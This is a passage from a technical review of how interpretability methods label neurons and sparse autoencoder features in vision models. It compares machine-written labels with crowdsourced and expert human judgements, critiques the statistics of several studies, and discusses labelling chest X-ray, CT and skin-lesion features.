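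P = π (1 − η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π (1 − η)ᵏ ηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π) ηᵏ (1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ],

where η is the raters' error rate and π is the prior, the probability that the concept is present before anyone has voted. This probability replaces the 0 or 1 in the correlation.

With an error rate of 13% and a prior of 1%, a photograph that two raters both tick has only a 31% probability of showing the object. If 100 of 10,000 photographs show umbrellas, two raters will both tick about 76 of them. They will also both tick about 167 of the other 9,900, because 0.13 × 0.13 is 1.7%. So only about 76 of the 243 photographs with two ticks show an umbrella. With a prior of 50%, the same two ticks give a probability of 98%.

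| Votes and error rate | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ticks from 2 raters, 13% error | 31% | 70% | 98% |
| 2 ticks from 2 raters, 23% error | 10% | 37% | 92% |
| 3 ticks from 3 raters, 23% error | 27% | 66% | 97% |
| 2 ticks from 3 raters, 23% error | 3% | 15% | 77% |

A majority vote would treat every row of this table as a definite yes.

The researchers set the prior in two ways. The first is to give every photograph the same prior, which was 1% in the 2025 study and 5% in 2026. The exact value matters less than it appears from the table, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. If a lower prior halves all the probabilities, the correlation stays the same. In the researchers' tests, any value from 2% to 20% worked well.

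The second takes a separate prior for each photograph from SigLIP, so the same votes can lead to opposite conclusions. Two ticks for "umbrella" make an umbrella probable if SigLIP's prior is 50%, but improbable if it is 1%. This removes many human errors, but it also overrules the raters when SigLIP is wrong.

The formula assumes that raters make mistakes independently and at the same rate on every photograph. But some photographs are harder to judge than others, and every rater could misjudge a parachute seen from below. The researchers tried a version in which the error rate varies between photographs and concepts, but it was slightly less accurate.

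### The two studies and their results

Both studies used 100 randomly chosen neurons from a late layer of each of two ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-50 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. Five methods labelled every neuron, which gave 1,000 labels. The 2025 study had two raters judge each of 90 photographs per label, which cost $720 ($0.72 per label). The 2026 study used three raters and 180 photographs per label, which cost $2,160 ($2.16 per label). The researchers estimate that random sampling with majority votes would have cost about $90,000 to reach the same accuracy.

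The raters tested five methods: CLIP-Dissect, MAIA, Describe-and-Dissect, INVERT and Linear Explanations. These were chosen with an automated test that used SigLIP in place of the raters. Linear Explanations describes a unit as a weighted sum of concepts, such as 2.7 · dog + 1.5 · cat. In the version tested, SigLIP estimates which concepts each image contains. INVERT can also combine concepts, as in "dog OR cat".

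Every concept in a label needs its own ratings, so the researchers limited both methods to one concept per neuron. This put Linear Explanations at a disadvantage. In the automated test, it scored 0.24 on ResNet-50 with one concept per neuron and 0.38 with an average of 4.7.

Linear Explanations had an average correlation of 0.195 in 2025 and 0.163 in 2026. The averages for the other methods were 0.160 and 0.122 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.124 and 0.092 for MAIA, 0.122 and 0.106 for INVERT, and 0.120 and 0.095 for Describe-and-Dissect. MAIA therefore fell from third place to last. Each figure is the mean of four results, from two models and two kinds of prior.

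These averages hide the effect of SigLIP, which the next table separates out. "Votes alone" means that every photograph had the same prior.

| Average correlation | SigLIP alone | Votes alone, 2025 | Votes alone, 2026 | Votes with SigLIP prior, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50: Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.126 | 0.180 |
| ResNet-50: CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.102 | 0.136 |
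| ResNet-50: INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.098 | 0.147 |
| ResNet-50: Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.101 | 0.118 |
| ResNet-50: MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| ViT-B/16: Linear Explanations | 0.297 | 0.151 | 0.102 | 0.245 |
| ViT-B/16: CLIP-Dissect | 0.185 | 0.123 | 0.093 | 0.157 |
| ViT-B/16: MAIA | 0.150 | 0.094 | 0.056 | 0.126 |
| ViT-B/16: INVERT | 0.134 | 0.077 | 0.064 | 0.117 |
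| ViT-B/16: Describe-and-Dissect | 0.105 | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.090 |

All the scores are low. The highest result with raters in the table, 0.245, corresponds to about 6% of the variation in activations. This is partly because no single concept describes some of the neurons. One in ResNet-50 responds to both trains and invertebrates. A few neurons in ViT-B/16 were much clearer, including one that seems to activate only on ibex and mountain goats, and some labels for that model scored above 0.5.

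When calculated from votes alone, nine of the ten scores were lower in 2026 than in 2025, although the same methods labelled neurons from the same layers. A score of 0.15 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people voted and how the researchers combined their votes.

### Why the language-model methods did not win

Oikarinen and colleagues found it somewhat surprising that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect did no better than simpler methods, and they suggest two reasons.

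One possible reason is that both methods start from the images with the highest activations, so their labels can be too specific to describe weaker responses. Linear Explanations was the only one of the five methods that fits the entire range of activations, which is a plausible reason for its lead. This doesn't explain why CLIP-Dissect also scored higher than MAIA, since CLIP-Dissect concentrates on strongly activating images too. CLIP-Dissect may have done better because its vocabulary consists of single common words, and a label such as "beetle" is less likely to be too narrow than a phrase of several words.

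The other suggested reason is that the language-model methods were inconsistent. They sometimes produced the best label, as when MAIA labelled one ResNet-50 neuron "Vibrant Green Elements in Nature". For other neurons, MAIA missed the concept, and sometimes it returned "Undetermined Selectivity", which raters then had to try to match to photographs.

The published standard errors show no sign that the scores of these methods vary more from neuron to neuron, as they should if inconsistency were the main problem. On ViT-B/16, with votes alone, the 2026 standard error was 0.012 for both MAIA and Linear Explanations, and 0.014 for CLIP-Dissect. This is weak evidence, because the figures also include rater noise and differences between neurons. A count of how often each method came first and last would be a better test.

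### How much of the ranking comes from SigLIP

SigLIP estimated the concepts for the winning labels, helped choose the photographs and supplied one of the two priors. It also scored the labels in the automated test that selected the finalists. An error in SigLIP could therefore produce a bad label and also raise that label's score, as can happen when a model judges its own labels.

Choosing the photographs is the least worrying of these roles, because the weights correct for it. A concept that SigLIP recognises badly gets a less precise score, but not a systematically lower one. Nothing similar corrects for SigLIP's effect on the prior. On ViT-B/16 in 2026, switching from a common prior to SigLIP's raised the score of Linear Explanations by 0.143, CLIP-Dissect by 0.063 and Describe-and-Dissect by 0.022. Linear Explanations' lead over CLIP-Dissect grew from 0.008 to 0.088.

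Bias toward SigLIP's own labels would produce this pattern, but rater error could too. Rater errors reduce scores most for rare concepts. If Linear Explanations' labels describe rarer concepts than the other methods' labels do, they would gain the most from a prior that removes those errors.

In 2026, *Beyond Top Activations* reported that, with votes alone, the top-scoring method's lead over CLIP-Dissect was not statistically significant (p = 0.06 for ResNet-50 and p = 0.43 for ViT-B/16). Its leads over the other three methods were significant on both models. The test treated the methods' scores as independent samples, although all five methods labelled the same neurons. Comparing the scores neuron by neuron might have detected a smaller difference.

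The researchers also checked SigLIP's influence by repeating the analysis with a prior from SigLIP 2, a newer model. Linear Explanations again performed best on both classifiers, although a prior from an unrelated model would have been more convincing.

In the other check, the researchers took each class in three other data sets, found the ResNet-50 neuron whose label was closest in meaning to the class name, and measured how well that neuron's activation identified the class. This check didn't use SigLIP as a scorer. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, neurons chosen with Linear Explanations had an average AUC of 0.787, compared with 0.763 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.697 for Describe-and-Dissect. On Places365, a collection of scenes, Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect were practically equal (0.727 and 0.726). MAIA wasn't part of this test.

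Linear Explanations also ranked first by votes alone on both models in both years. This is good evidence that its labels were at least as accurate as those of the other methods, but the size of its lead over CLIP-Dissect is uncertain.

#### Whether the ranking is stable

The 2025 study also concluded that the methods ranked in the same order whether SigLIP or people judged the labels, and took this as support for automated scoring. With votes alone, all five methods kept their places on ViT-B/16, but Describe-and-Dissect moved from fourth place to second on ResNet-50.

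In 2026, the rankings changed more on ViT-B/16, where MAIA dropped from third to last, than on ResNet-50, where Describe-and-Dissect moved up one place. The ResNet-50 scores of Describe-and-Dissect, CLIP-Dissect and INVERT were within 0.004 of one another, less than half a standard error.

SigLIP and the raters agree on the best method, but the order of the last three is not established. An automated score is good enough to discard a clearly worse method such as MILAN, which scored 0.09 and 0.02 on the two models, but not to determine whether INVERT is better than MAIA.

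### Models, raters and units outside the study

The study ran two of the methods on different language models from the ones they originally used. MAIA used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 with vision. Running it cost about $65 for the ResNet-50 neurons and $116 for the ViT-B/16 neurons. Describe-and-Dissect used Llama 3.1 8B instead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. The researchers expected neither change to hurt performance, citing GPT-4o's better performance and earlier tests in which the older Llama 2 had outperformed GPT-3.5 Turbo. Newer models may write better labels, and neither study tested the simplest current procedure, a single request with exemplars and negatives.

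The raters were non-experts in the United States who had completed more than 10,000 approved tasks and had an approval rate above 98%. They often disagreed. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.27 for the ResNet-50 labels and 0.19 for the ViT-B/16 labels, compared with 0.40 when raters judged the clear ImageNet classes. The true error rate in the main study may therefore have been higher than 23%, although vague labels also cause disagreement. The researchers warn that such raters may favour simple labels over correct ones that require specialist knowledge.

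All the units were late-layer neurons, not sparse autoencoder features. The researchers think that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect might do better on features, since a feature with one meaning is easier to describe from the images that activate it most. The result for neurons is therefore a poor guide to the pipelines that now label features, and it isn't a good reason to choose CLIP-Dissect over a vision-language model for labelling them.

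### How many ratings to buy

In the test with known ImageNet classes, SigLIP alone was about as accurate as 100 human ratings per label combined with SigLIP's prior, or 800 human ratings per label without it. The researchers therefore recommend automated scoring for budgets under 100 ratings per label, a combination of automated scoring and human ratings for 100 to 1,000, and human ratings alone above that. The 2026 study, with 540 ratings per label, is in the middle range.

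These thresholds probably favour SigLIP too much. They come from only ten neurons and from classes that the researchers picked because they were unambiguous, and an image-text model recognises such classes easily. SigLIP could be far less accurate for a label such as "objects facing left", in which case even a much smaller number of human votes would be worth buying.

A thousand ratings cost only $4 at the study's prices, so testing 50 labels with human raters alone, at a thousand ratings per label, would cost $200. A researcher whose labelling method relies on SigLIP should consider paying for this test, and should choose the photographs by activation alone or with a model unrelated to SigLIP.

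Choosing more careful raters may help more than adding raters. When three of the researchers themselves judged 150 photographs for each of the ten neurons, their kappa was 0.77. If careful raters made mistakes on 5% of photographs, two ticks would raise a prior probability of 5% to 95%. At the crowd's error rate of 23%, two ticks would raise it only to 37%.

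## Where model labels and human labels agree and differ

The crowdsourced scores measure how well a label predicts a neuron's activations, not whether a person who studied the same neuron would have written a similar label. Few researchers have directly compared machine-written labels with human-written ones. Researchers more often ask people to rate labels or choose between them, and the results depend heavily on what those people are shown.

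### Experts using MAIA's tools

MAIA's developers made the most direct comparison between model and human labels. Eight interpretability researchers received the same prompt and Python functions as MAIA, ran their own experiments and returned labels in the same format. They labelled a quarter of the neurons MAIA labelled, with one expert per neuron.

The developers knew the true concept for each of the 85 synthetic neurons. For each comparison, ten Amazon Mechanical Turk workers read the true concept, such as "tail", and picked the better match from two descriptions, such as "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". They preferred MAIA's descriptions to those of the older captioner MILAN in 73% of trials, the experts' to MILAN's in 83%, and MAIA's to the experts' in 53%.

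The 53% result is too close to 50% to show that MAIA did better than the experts. It comes from only about 210 choices, about ten for each of 21 or so neurons (a quarter of the 85), so chance alone could move it by seven percentage points in either direction. The published margins of error, all 0.1 points or less, are far too small for this number of choices. MAIA's lead over MILAN is much more certain because it comes from about 850 choices.

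The workers saw only text and had to pick one of the two descriptions, so a description could win by being less wrong than the other. "Fluffy and textured animal tails" is easily the better match for "tail" in the example above, even though it excludes a lizard's tail. The percentages rank the labelling methods but don't measure how often each was right.

#### Real neurons

Real neurons have no known correct labels, so the developers used the generation test described earlier, in which GPT-4 writes a shared pool of image prompts and matches them to the labels being tested. The table shows how strongly the neurons responded to the images generated from those prompts.

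| Average activation on pictures matching the label | MILAN | MAIA | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

The developers conclude that MAIA often did about as well as the experts. The averages for DINO and CLIP support this, but the scores differ considerably in some layers. In the second-to-last group of layers in ResNet-152, the experts scored 2.59, while MAIA and MILAN both scored 1.28. In layer 9 of DINO, the experts scored 8.64 and MAIA 6.31. MAIA mostly scored higher than the experts in early layers. All these differences are uncertain, since the experts labelled only about six neurons in each of the two layers where they did much better.

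GPT-4's role in the test also limits the claim, because labels that differ in accuracy can get nearly equal scores. Suppose that, for the invented umbrella unit, MAIA writes "open umbrellas" and an expert writes "ribbed canopies". GPT-4 might match umbrella pictures from the pool to both labels. The two would then score nearly the same, although only the expert's label covers parachutes and tents.

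The test may also favour MAIA, because MAIA runs on GPT-4 with vision and a closely related model interprets the labels. That model may interpret MAIA's wording more accurately than an expert's. If an expert writes "spokes" for any lines that radiate from a centre, GPT-4 may write prompts only for bicycle wheels, and the expert's label then scores lower because of GPT-4's misreading. Having people write or match the prompts for some of the neurons would show how much this affects the scores.

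### GPT-4 and human object tags

Human annotations can also be used indirectly in a comparison, when people name the objects in images and a program turns those names into labels for neurons. *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compared such a program with GPT-4 and CLIP-Dissect on a late layer of 64 neurons in a classifier for ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, kitchens and streets.

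The images came from ADE20K, a collection in which people have marked and named the objects. For each neuron, the researchers formed one group of images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and another that activated it to at most 20%. Their own method, concept induction, uses formal logic to search about two million Wikipedia categories for one, or a combination, that fits the objects in the first group but not those in the second.

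GPT-4 received lists of object names instead of images. The lists covered every image in the first group and one image per scene class from the second. The researchers prompted GPT-4 for three kinds of object or scene that set the first group apart, and kept one. The study therefore tests how well GPT-4 summarises human annotations of images, not how well it interprets images. It also doesn't compare GPT-4's labels with human labels, because no person labelled the neurons.

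Dalal and colleagues tested each label by using it as a search term in Google Images. They counted a label as confirmed if at least 80% of the pictures they tested activated the neuron. They then used pictures they had set aside to test whether the neuron responded more strongly to pictures for its own label than to those for other labels.

| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
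| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Distinct confirmed labels | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Distinct labels after the statistical test, as published | 19 | 5 | 12 |
| The same, recounted from the results for each neuron | 18 | 5 | 14 |

The published total of 12 for GPT-4 appears to be a mistake. Two of the neurons GPT-4 labelled failed the statistical test, but their labels, "Living Room" and "Urban Street Scene", passed for other neurons, so all 14 labels remain. One concept induction label, "building", drops out because the only neuron with that label failed.

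Dalal and colleagues consider concept induction the best method partly because it produced the most distinct labels. But if three neurons all respond to bathrooms, they should all get the same label. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for the most neurons, 27 of the 50 that activated on any image.

GPT-4's advantage may come from naming whole scenes, which the classifier had learned to recognise. For neuron 62, concept induction returned "sideboard" and GPT-4 returned "Dining Room". The neuron was activated by 21% of the sideboard pictures and 95% of the dining-room pictures.

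Confirmation is a weak test, however, because it doesn't measure how often other pictures activate the neuron. Concept induction labelled neuron 43 "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a main road. The neuron activated for 96% of the pictures for this label, but also for 85% of the pictures for other labels, so almost any label would pass the test.

The threshold for counting a neuron as active also appears to have been low. Dalal and colleagues give it as 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but this doesn't fit their results. For neuron 8, 54% of the pictures for other labels count as active, although their median activation was only 0.32, compared with 5.34 for the neuron's own label.

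### Raters who see only the strongest images

For Describe-and-Dissect, Bai and colleagues asked people to rate labels rather than write them. For each neuron, raters saw the ten images that activated it most strongly and labels from four methods. They scored each label from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and picked the best one. Three people rated each of 800 neurons in ResNet-50.

| ResNet-50 | Mean rating | Chosen as best |
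|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 50.9% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23.1% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13.3% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 12.7% |

Describe-and-Dissect also came first on 200 neurons in ResNet-18, a smaller network trained to recognise places. Its mean rating there was 4.14, and raters chose its label as best 54.7% of the time.

These results show that people accept Describe-and-Dissect's labels as descriptions of the most strongly activating images. The set-up probably favoured Describe-and-Dissect, because it had selected the ten images that raters saw. Its phrases can also describe ten particular images more fully than CLIP-Dissect's single words can. However, when raters in *Beyond Top Activations* judged images from the whole range of activations, CLIP-Dissect scored higher than Describe-and-Dissect.

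### A survey of 16 people

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* compares its captioned-patch scores with scores based on a survey of 16 people about two features. Over 14 images, the correlation between the model-based and human-based scores was 0.62, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.13 to 0.87.

The interval is too wide to show whether the model is a good substitute for people or a nearly useless one. At 0.13, the model's scores would explain less than 2% of the variation in the human scores, and at 0.87 they would explain about 76%. The survey is still evidence that the correlation is positive. If the correlation stayed at 0.62 over 100 independent images, the interval would narrow to about 0.48 to 0.73.

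Even this wide interval may be too narrow, because images for the same feature aren't fully independent. If one of the two features was easier for both the model and the participants, that difference alone could produce a positive correlation. Adding participants would make the human scores more precise but wouldn't show whether the result holds for other features. A survey of 100 images would be much more informative if they came from 50 features rather than two.

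### How much people disagree with one another

A model's label can differ from one person's label and still match another's. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* measured this variation between people by collecting about three descriptions for each of roughly 300 features in each of six vision models. For each feature, participants saw nine images that strongly activated it, heatmaps of where it activated, and an artificial image designed to activate it as much as possible. They wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

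The researchers embedded the descriptions and calculated the cosine similarity between descriptions of the same feature. The median similarity ranged from 0.433 for DINOv2 to 0.519 for the larger of two supervised classifiers. Participants agreed least about DINOv2's features but were most confident about them, with an average rating of 3.68, so confidence is a poor reason to treat one person's label as the right answer.

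In a separate task, participants clicked where they expected a feature to activate in a new image. On a scale where chance is 50, median scores ranged from 71 for DINOv2 to 86 for the larger supervised classifier. When a model's features were easier to locate, people also tended to describe them more similarly (a correlation of 0.82). This suggests that people disagreed partly because some features were harder to understand, not only because they chose different words for the same idea. The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only six models.

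#### Disagreement about whether a sentence fits an image

People also disagree when someone else supplies the wording. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, gave annotators 225 photographs, each with a sentence. Five people judged whether each photograph showed its sentence to be true, contradicted it, or did neither. They also explained their answers and rated their confidence from 1 to 6.

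All five annotators agreed on only 92 of the 225 items. Four agreed on another 68, and at most three agreed on the remaining 65. By these counts, two annotators chosen at random would give the same answer about 69% of the time. Average confidence fell only a little, from 5.41 on unanimous items to 4.76 on items with a three-to-two split.

The same five people had first judged each sentence against a written caption instead of the photograph. Seeing the photograph reduced disagreement on 63 items and increased it on 85. Riedler and colleagues also compared the annotators' explanations for the 170 items on which the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 157 of 850 pairs, the annotator gave the same answer both times but for a different reason. Similarly, two people who both accept "celebration" as a label for a photograph may be thinking of different things, such as balloons or people hugging.

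These figures probably overstate the disagreement for ordinary concept labels. The researchers chose sentences that earlier annotators had considered neither proved nor contradicted by the caption. It is usually much easier to judge whether a photograph shows an umbrella, but labels such as "festive settings" or "neutral expressions" are more like the sentences in the study.

Human disagreement doesn't explain every error by a model. On the 217 photographs for which one answer had a majority, an annotator chosen at random matched that answer about 83% of the time. This slightly overstates human accuracy, because the annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight vision-language model, matched the majority on 55% of these photographs. It matched on 88% when most people considered the sentence true, but on only 34% when most thought the photograph contradicted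 it. A model with a similar weakness, if used to judge concept labels, would make mistakes on images that don't fit the label.

Human labels are more useful when treated as a sample of reasonable answers than as a single correct answer. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, which introduced MILAN, collected three human descriptions per neuron and warns that such annotations may be noisy. Three descriptions are at least enough to check whether a model's label differs more from the human labels than they differ from one another.

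### Four ways in which labels differ

#### Too specific

A label can include a detail that isn't needed to activate the unit. "Fluffy and textured animal tails", from the comparison of MAIA's labels, is too narrow for a synthetic neuron that responds to any tail. Pictures that match this label activate the neuron, so precision is high, but recall is low because the label misses smooth tails.

#### Too general

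Describe-and-Dissect's first candidate for one neuron, "visual elements", is true of any picture, so its recall is perfect but its precision is low.

When one label is broader than another, it isn't always clear which is wrong. For neuron 1 in the study by Dalal and colleagues, concept induction returned "crosswalk" and GPT-4 returned "Street Scene". The neuron activated for 89% of the crosswalk pictures and 92% of the street scenes. The researchers noticed that it also activated for some pictures without a crosswalk, perhaps because they showed other parts of a road, so "Street Scene" may be right and "crosswalk" too narrow. A researcher could test this by counting how many of the images that activate the neuron show a crosswalk.

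#### An object instead of a texture

Dalal and colleagues point out that CLIP-Dissect may return "zebra" when the relevant concept is stripes. Testing a "zebra" unit on pictures of striped shirts and of brown horses would show whether it responds to the pattern or the animal. The AlexNet unit that Network Dissection labelled "crosswalk" and a human annotator labelled "horizontal lines" could be another case of a pattern labelled as an object.

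#### One meaning out of several

MILAN's label for the unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes left out the cupcakes. A study's procedure can also leave out concepts that the labeller named. In Dalal and colleagues' study, for example, GPT-4 returned three concepts for each neuron, but the researchers kept only one.

This kind of label also has high precision and low recall, so the scores alone can't distinguish it from a label that is too specific. Looking at the images the label misses usually shows which problem it has. If the label is too specific, the missed images resemble the ones it describes, as smooth tails resemble fluffy ones. If the unit has a second meaning, the missed images show something unrelated, such as cupcakes.

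### Measuring agreement between free-text labels

The quickest way to compare two labels is to convert both into embeddings and calculate their similarity, but the result depends on the measure. Bai and colleagues compared labels for the output units of ResNet-50 with the true class names in three ways:

| Similarity to the class name | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| MPNet, a sentence-embedding model | 0.279 | 0.459 |
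| CLIP's text embeddings | 0.708 | 0.760 |
| BERTScore, which compares the words in context | 0.821 | 0.829 |

MILAN's labels look close to the class names on BERTScore but far from them on MPNet. The gap between the two labelling methods is 0.18 on MPNet and only 0.008 on BERTScore, so a single similarity score doesn't show whether agreement is good.

Text similarity can also give high scores to labels that mean almost nothing. Bai and colleagues compared labels with the human descriptions collected for MILAN and found that labelling every neuron "depictions" scored better than any labelling method. They suspect that the human descriptions differ so much from one another that a generic word is closer to them on average than a specific one. Any such comparison therefore needs a constant label and a set of shuffled labels as baselines.

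People or language models can instead grade how similar two labels are. A grader can recognise that "sofa" and "couch" mean the same thing, and that "open umbrellas" and "closed umbrellas" don't. But a grader who sees only the words may not realise that two different phrases apply to the same pictures, as "crosswalk" and "horizontal lines" do in a collection where every photograph of a crosswalk shows horizontal lines and no other photograph does.

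A better method is to have a judge apply both labels to the same images. Suppose a judge finds that "street scene" applies to 60 of 200 images and "crosswalk" to 20, all of which are also street scenes. The labels give the same answer for 160 images, or 80%. But they would agree on 66% by chance, because both usually get a no. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, on the same scale as Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (0.80 − 0.66) / (1 − 0.66) ≈ 0.41.

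The overlap also shows that "crosswalk" is a narrower label than "street scene", since every crosswalk image is a street scene but only a third of the street scenes show a crosswalk. The 40 street scenes without a crosswalk help determine which label is better, because "crosswalk" is too specific if they activate the unit and "street scene" is too general if they don't. The images should include enough examples of both concepts, since a random sample might contain no crosswalks.

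The kappa between two people's labels gives a standard for judging the model's. If two people's labels for a unit have a kappa of 0.45, a model whose labels reach 0.41 with each person's agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other. The model's 0.41 would be poor if the two people had reached 0.90.

When people use labels to pick out images, the task can make the labels look better than they are. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, 62 participants chose which of two new images strongly activated a ResNet-50 neuron. The researchers had replaced the strongest examples with images from the middle of the activation range, which carried little information about the neuron. Participants were still right 60% of the time rather than the expected 50%, probably because they also saw the weakest examples, which helped them rule out the wrong answer. The equivalent control in a test of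 labels is to repeat the task with an uninformative label and measure how much the real label improves on it.

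## Labelling medical images and biological neurons

Anyone can spot a wrong label for ordinary photographs by looking at the exemplars, but if a labeller describes an X-ray feature as "fluid around the left lung", most interpretability researchers can't tell whether the exemplars show it. A model's scores for its own labels, such as GPT-4.1's for tissue features, can't show whether the labels are right either.

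With living neurons, the pictures may be easy to recognise, but measuring a neuron's response to a new picture requires an animal experiment. Researchers therefore often use a model to predict the response.

### Chest X-rays labelled from text

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) labelled features of MAIRA-2, a model that writes the findings section of chest X-ray reports. MAIRA-2 receives up to three X-rays along with text, such as the reason for the examination and the report on an earlier X-ray. This input forms a sequence of images and word fragments, and each feature has an activation at every position in the sequence.

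GPT-4o wrote the labels from text alone, because other studies had questioned how reliably GPT-4 models interpret chest X-rays. For each feature, it received 50 examples, half with no activation and half from the top tenth of activations. Each example contained the text up to the relevant position and the next 100 characters, with a placeholder for each image. GPT-4o then evaluated each label in a detection test on 200 examples from other patients.

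The pipeline labelled 16,299 of the 16,384 features, but only 288 (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, and 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Many of the remaining labels may be uninformative too, since a judge that always predicts yes gets 0.67 on a balanced test. One feature that was active at 87% of positions scored exactly 0.67 with the label "Detailed comparison with prior images highlighting interval changes". Recall was consistently higher than precision, which suggests that the labels were too general. Seventeen features shared the label "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings".

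The highest-scoring labels included chest tube placement or removal (0.96) and the word "however" (0.93). The chest tube label predicts which passages activate the feature. It may not predict how the feature responds to an X-ray showing a tube that nobody has mentioned, because neither the labeller nor the judge was given any X-rays.

#### What the missing images cost

To estimate the loss, Bouzid and colleagues added the findings section of each report to the labeller's examples as a description of the X-ray. This didn't increase the number of interpretable features. They note that many examples already contained part of the findings, which would have reduced the benefit. Reports also leave out details radiologists see no reason to mention, such as a slightly rotated patient.

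The test provides little evidence about features that respond directly to an X-ray. The researchers kept only one position per image, so images account for at most three of the roughly 220 positions per case. A large improvement for features active at those positions would hardly change the total. Without the added findings, GPT-4o had almost no useful information about those positions, because the text before the first image is mostly fixed instructions.

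Bouzid and colleagues suggest labelling the features with a multimodal model that is competent in radiology. They also found that they had trained the autoencoder with its groups of features in reverse order of size, which seems to have made the features slightly less interpretable. The low scores therefore have several possible causes besides the missing images.

Even high-scoring labels were poor predictors of what the features do. The researchers strengthened 67 features, most with an F1 above 0.85, and had GPT-4o compare the reports before and after. Changes unrelated to the label were more common than related ones. For example, strengthening a feature labelled "Immediate notification of findings by telephone upon discovery", which had an F1 of 0.86, added a collapsed lung to one report but no mention of a telephone call. Anyone correcting a medical model by adjusting its labelled features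 would have to test each adjustment separately.

### A labeller trained on medical images

*MedSAE* (2025) used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model, to name features of MedCLIP, an image-text model for medicine. The label with the highest detection accuracy, 0.82, was "Severe pulmonary edema with significant air trapping and subcutaneous emphysema". This label names three separate conditions, and the accuracy doesn't show whether the feature depends on all of them. The paper concludes that medical experts still need to check the labels.

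Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used MedGemma 27B to label features found in 909,873 CT and MRI images. The features came from two vision models, the general-purpose DINOv3 and the medical model BiomedParse. For each model, the researchers labelled the 100 features with the highest value of

M = C · S.

C is the average overlap between the sets of organs visible in a feature's ten most strongly activating images. S is higher when a few types of organ account for most of the organs in those images.

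A program took the 20 images that activated a feature most and picked five that differed as much as possible from one another. MedGemma received these five with metadata on the scan type, orientation, anatomy and patient demographics, and wrote a description. A second instance of MedGemma then ranked that description against four others by how well they fitted the same five images. The correct description came first for 83 of the 100 DINOv3 features and 70 of the 100 BiomedParse features, compared with 20 expected by chance in each set.

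#### What random distractors make easy

The four distractors were randomly chosen descriptions of other features. If the images are abdominal CT scans, the judge can easily reject descriptions of a knee or a brain.

Suppose the judge can recognise only the body region, and the descriptions are spread evenly over ten regions. It picks at random among the descriptions that name the right region. If p is the chance that a distractor names the same region, the judge's accuracy is

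(1 − (1 − p)⁵) / (5p),

which is 82% for p = 0.1. A judge with no finer knowledge of anatomy could therefore do about as well as MedGemma did on DINOv3.

The difference between the two models is also hard to interpret, because BiomedParse's distractors would have been harder to reject if its features have more similar descriptions. A stricter test would use descriptions of features with similar exemplars, such as "CT at the level of the liver" and "CT at the level of the kidneys". It would also use new images, including some that don't activate the feature.

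#### Whether the metadata could supply the label

MedGemma could plausibly have written many of the descriptions from the metadata alone. Wesp and colleagues selected features whose top images show the same organs, then gave MedGemma information about the anatomy in each image. MedGemma could have found the shared organs by comparing the five metadata records. According to the paper, the descriptions capture modality, imaging plane, anatomy and demographics, the same kinds of information as the metadata.

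A description based on metadata can still be correct. A feature that responds to abdominal CT scans should get that label whether MedGemma recognised the abdomen in the images or read about it in the metadata. But the result doesn't show that MedGemma could label a feature for something the metadata leaves out, such as a tumour. The image collection excludes pathological cases, so the study didn't test the labelling of disease.

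The missing control is to write labels from metadata alone, from images alone and from both, then score all three sets the same way. If the metadata labels do as well as the combined ones, the images added nothing that the test can detect. Wesp and colleagues also had features from an untrained copy of BiomedParse, but did not label them because they lacked semantic structure. Labelling these features would have shown how many of the 100 descriptions the judge gets right when the features mean little.

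### Skin lesions and similar negatives

Bouanani and colleagues also tested their similar negatives on ISIC 2019, a collection of about 25,000 magnified photographs of skin lesions. They labelled 64 sparse autoencoder features from WhyLesion-CLIP, an image-text model for this kind of photograph, using 16 exemplars and 16 similar negatives for each feature. The open-weight models from their earlier experiments tended to write generic, non-medical labels, so they used GPT-5.2 to write the candidate labels.

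The candidate labels were the collection's eight diagnoses and labels that GPT-5.2 wrote, either from exemplars alone or from exemplars and similar negatives. The researchers had no suitable image generator, so they relied on simulation scores, using the dermatology model DermLIP instead of SigLIP.

| Average simulation score | Diagnoses only | Labels from exemplars added | Labels from exemplars and negatives added |
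|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.215 | 0.228 | 0.229 |
| SemanticLens | 0.183 | 0.160 | 0.200 |
| Full subtraction (γ = 1) | 0.122 | 0.181 | 0.216 |
| Half subtraction (γ = 0.5) | 0.167 | 0.216 | 0.253 |
| Linear Explanations | 0.140 | 0.129 | 0.185 |

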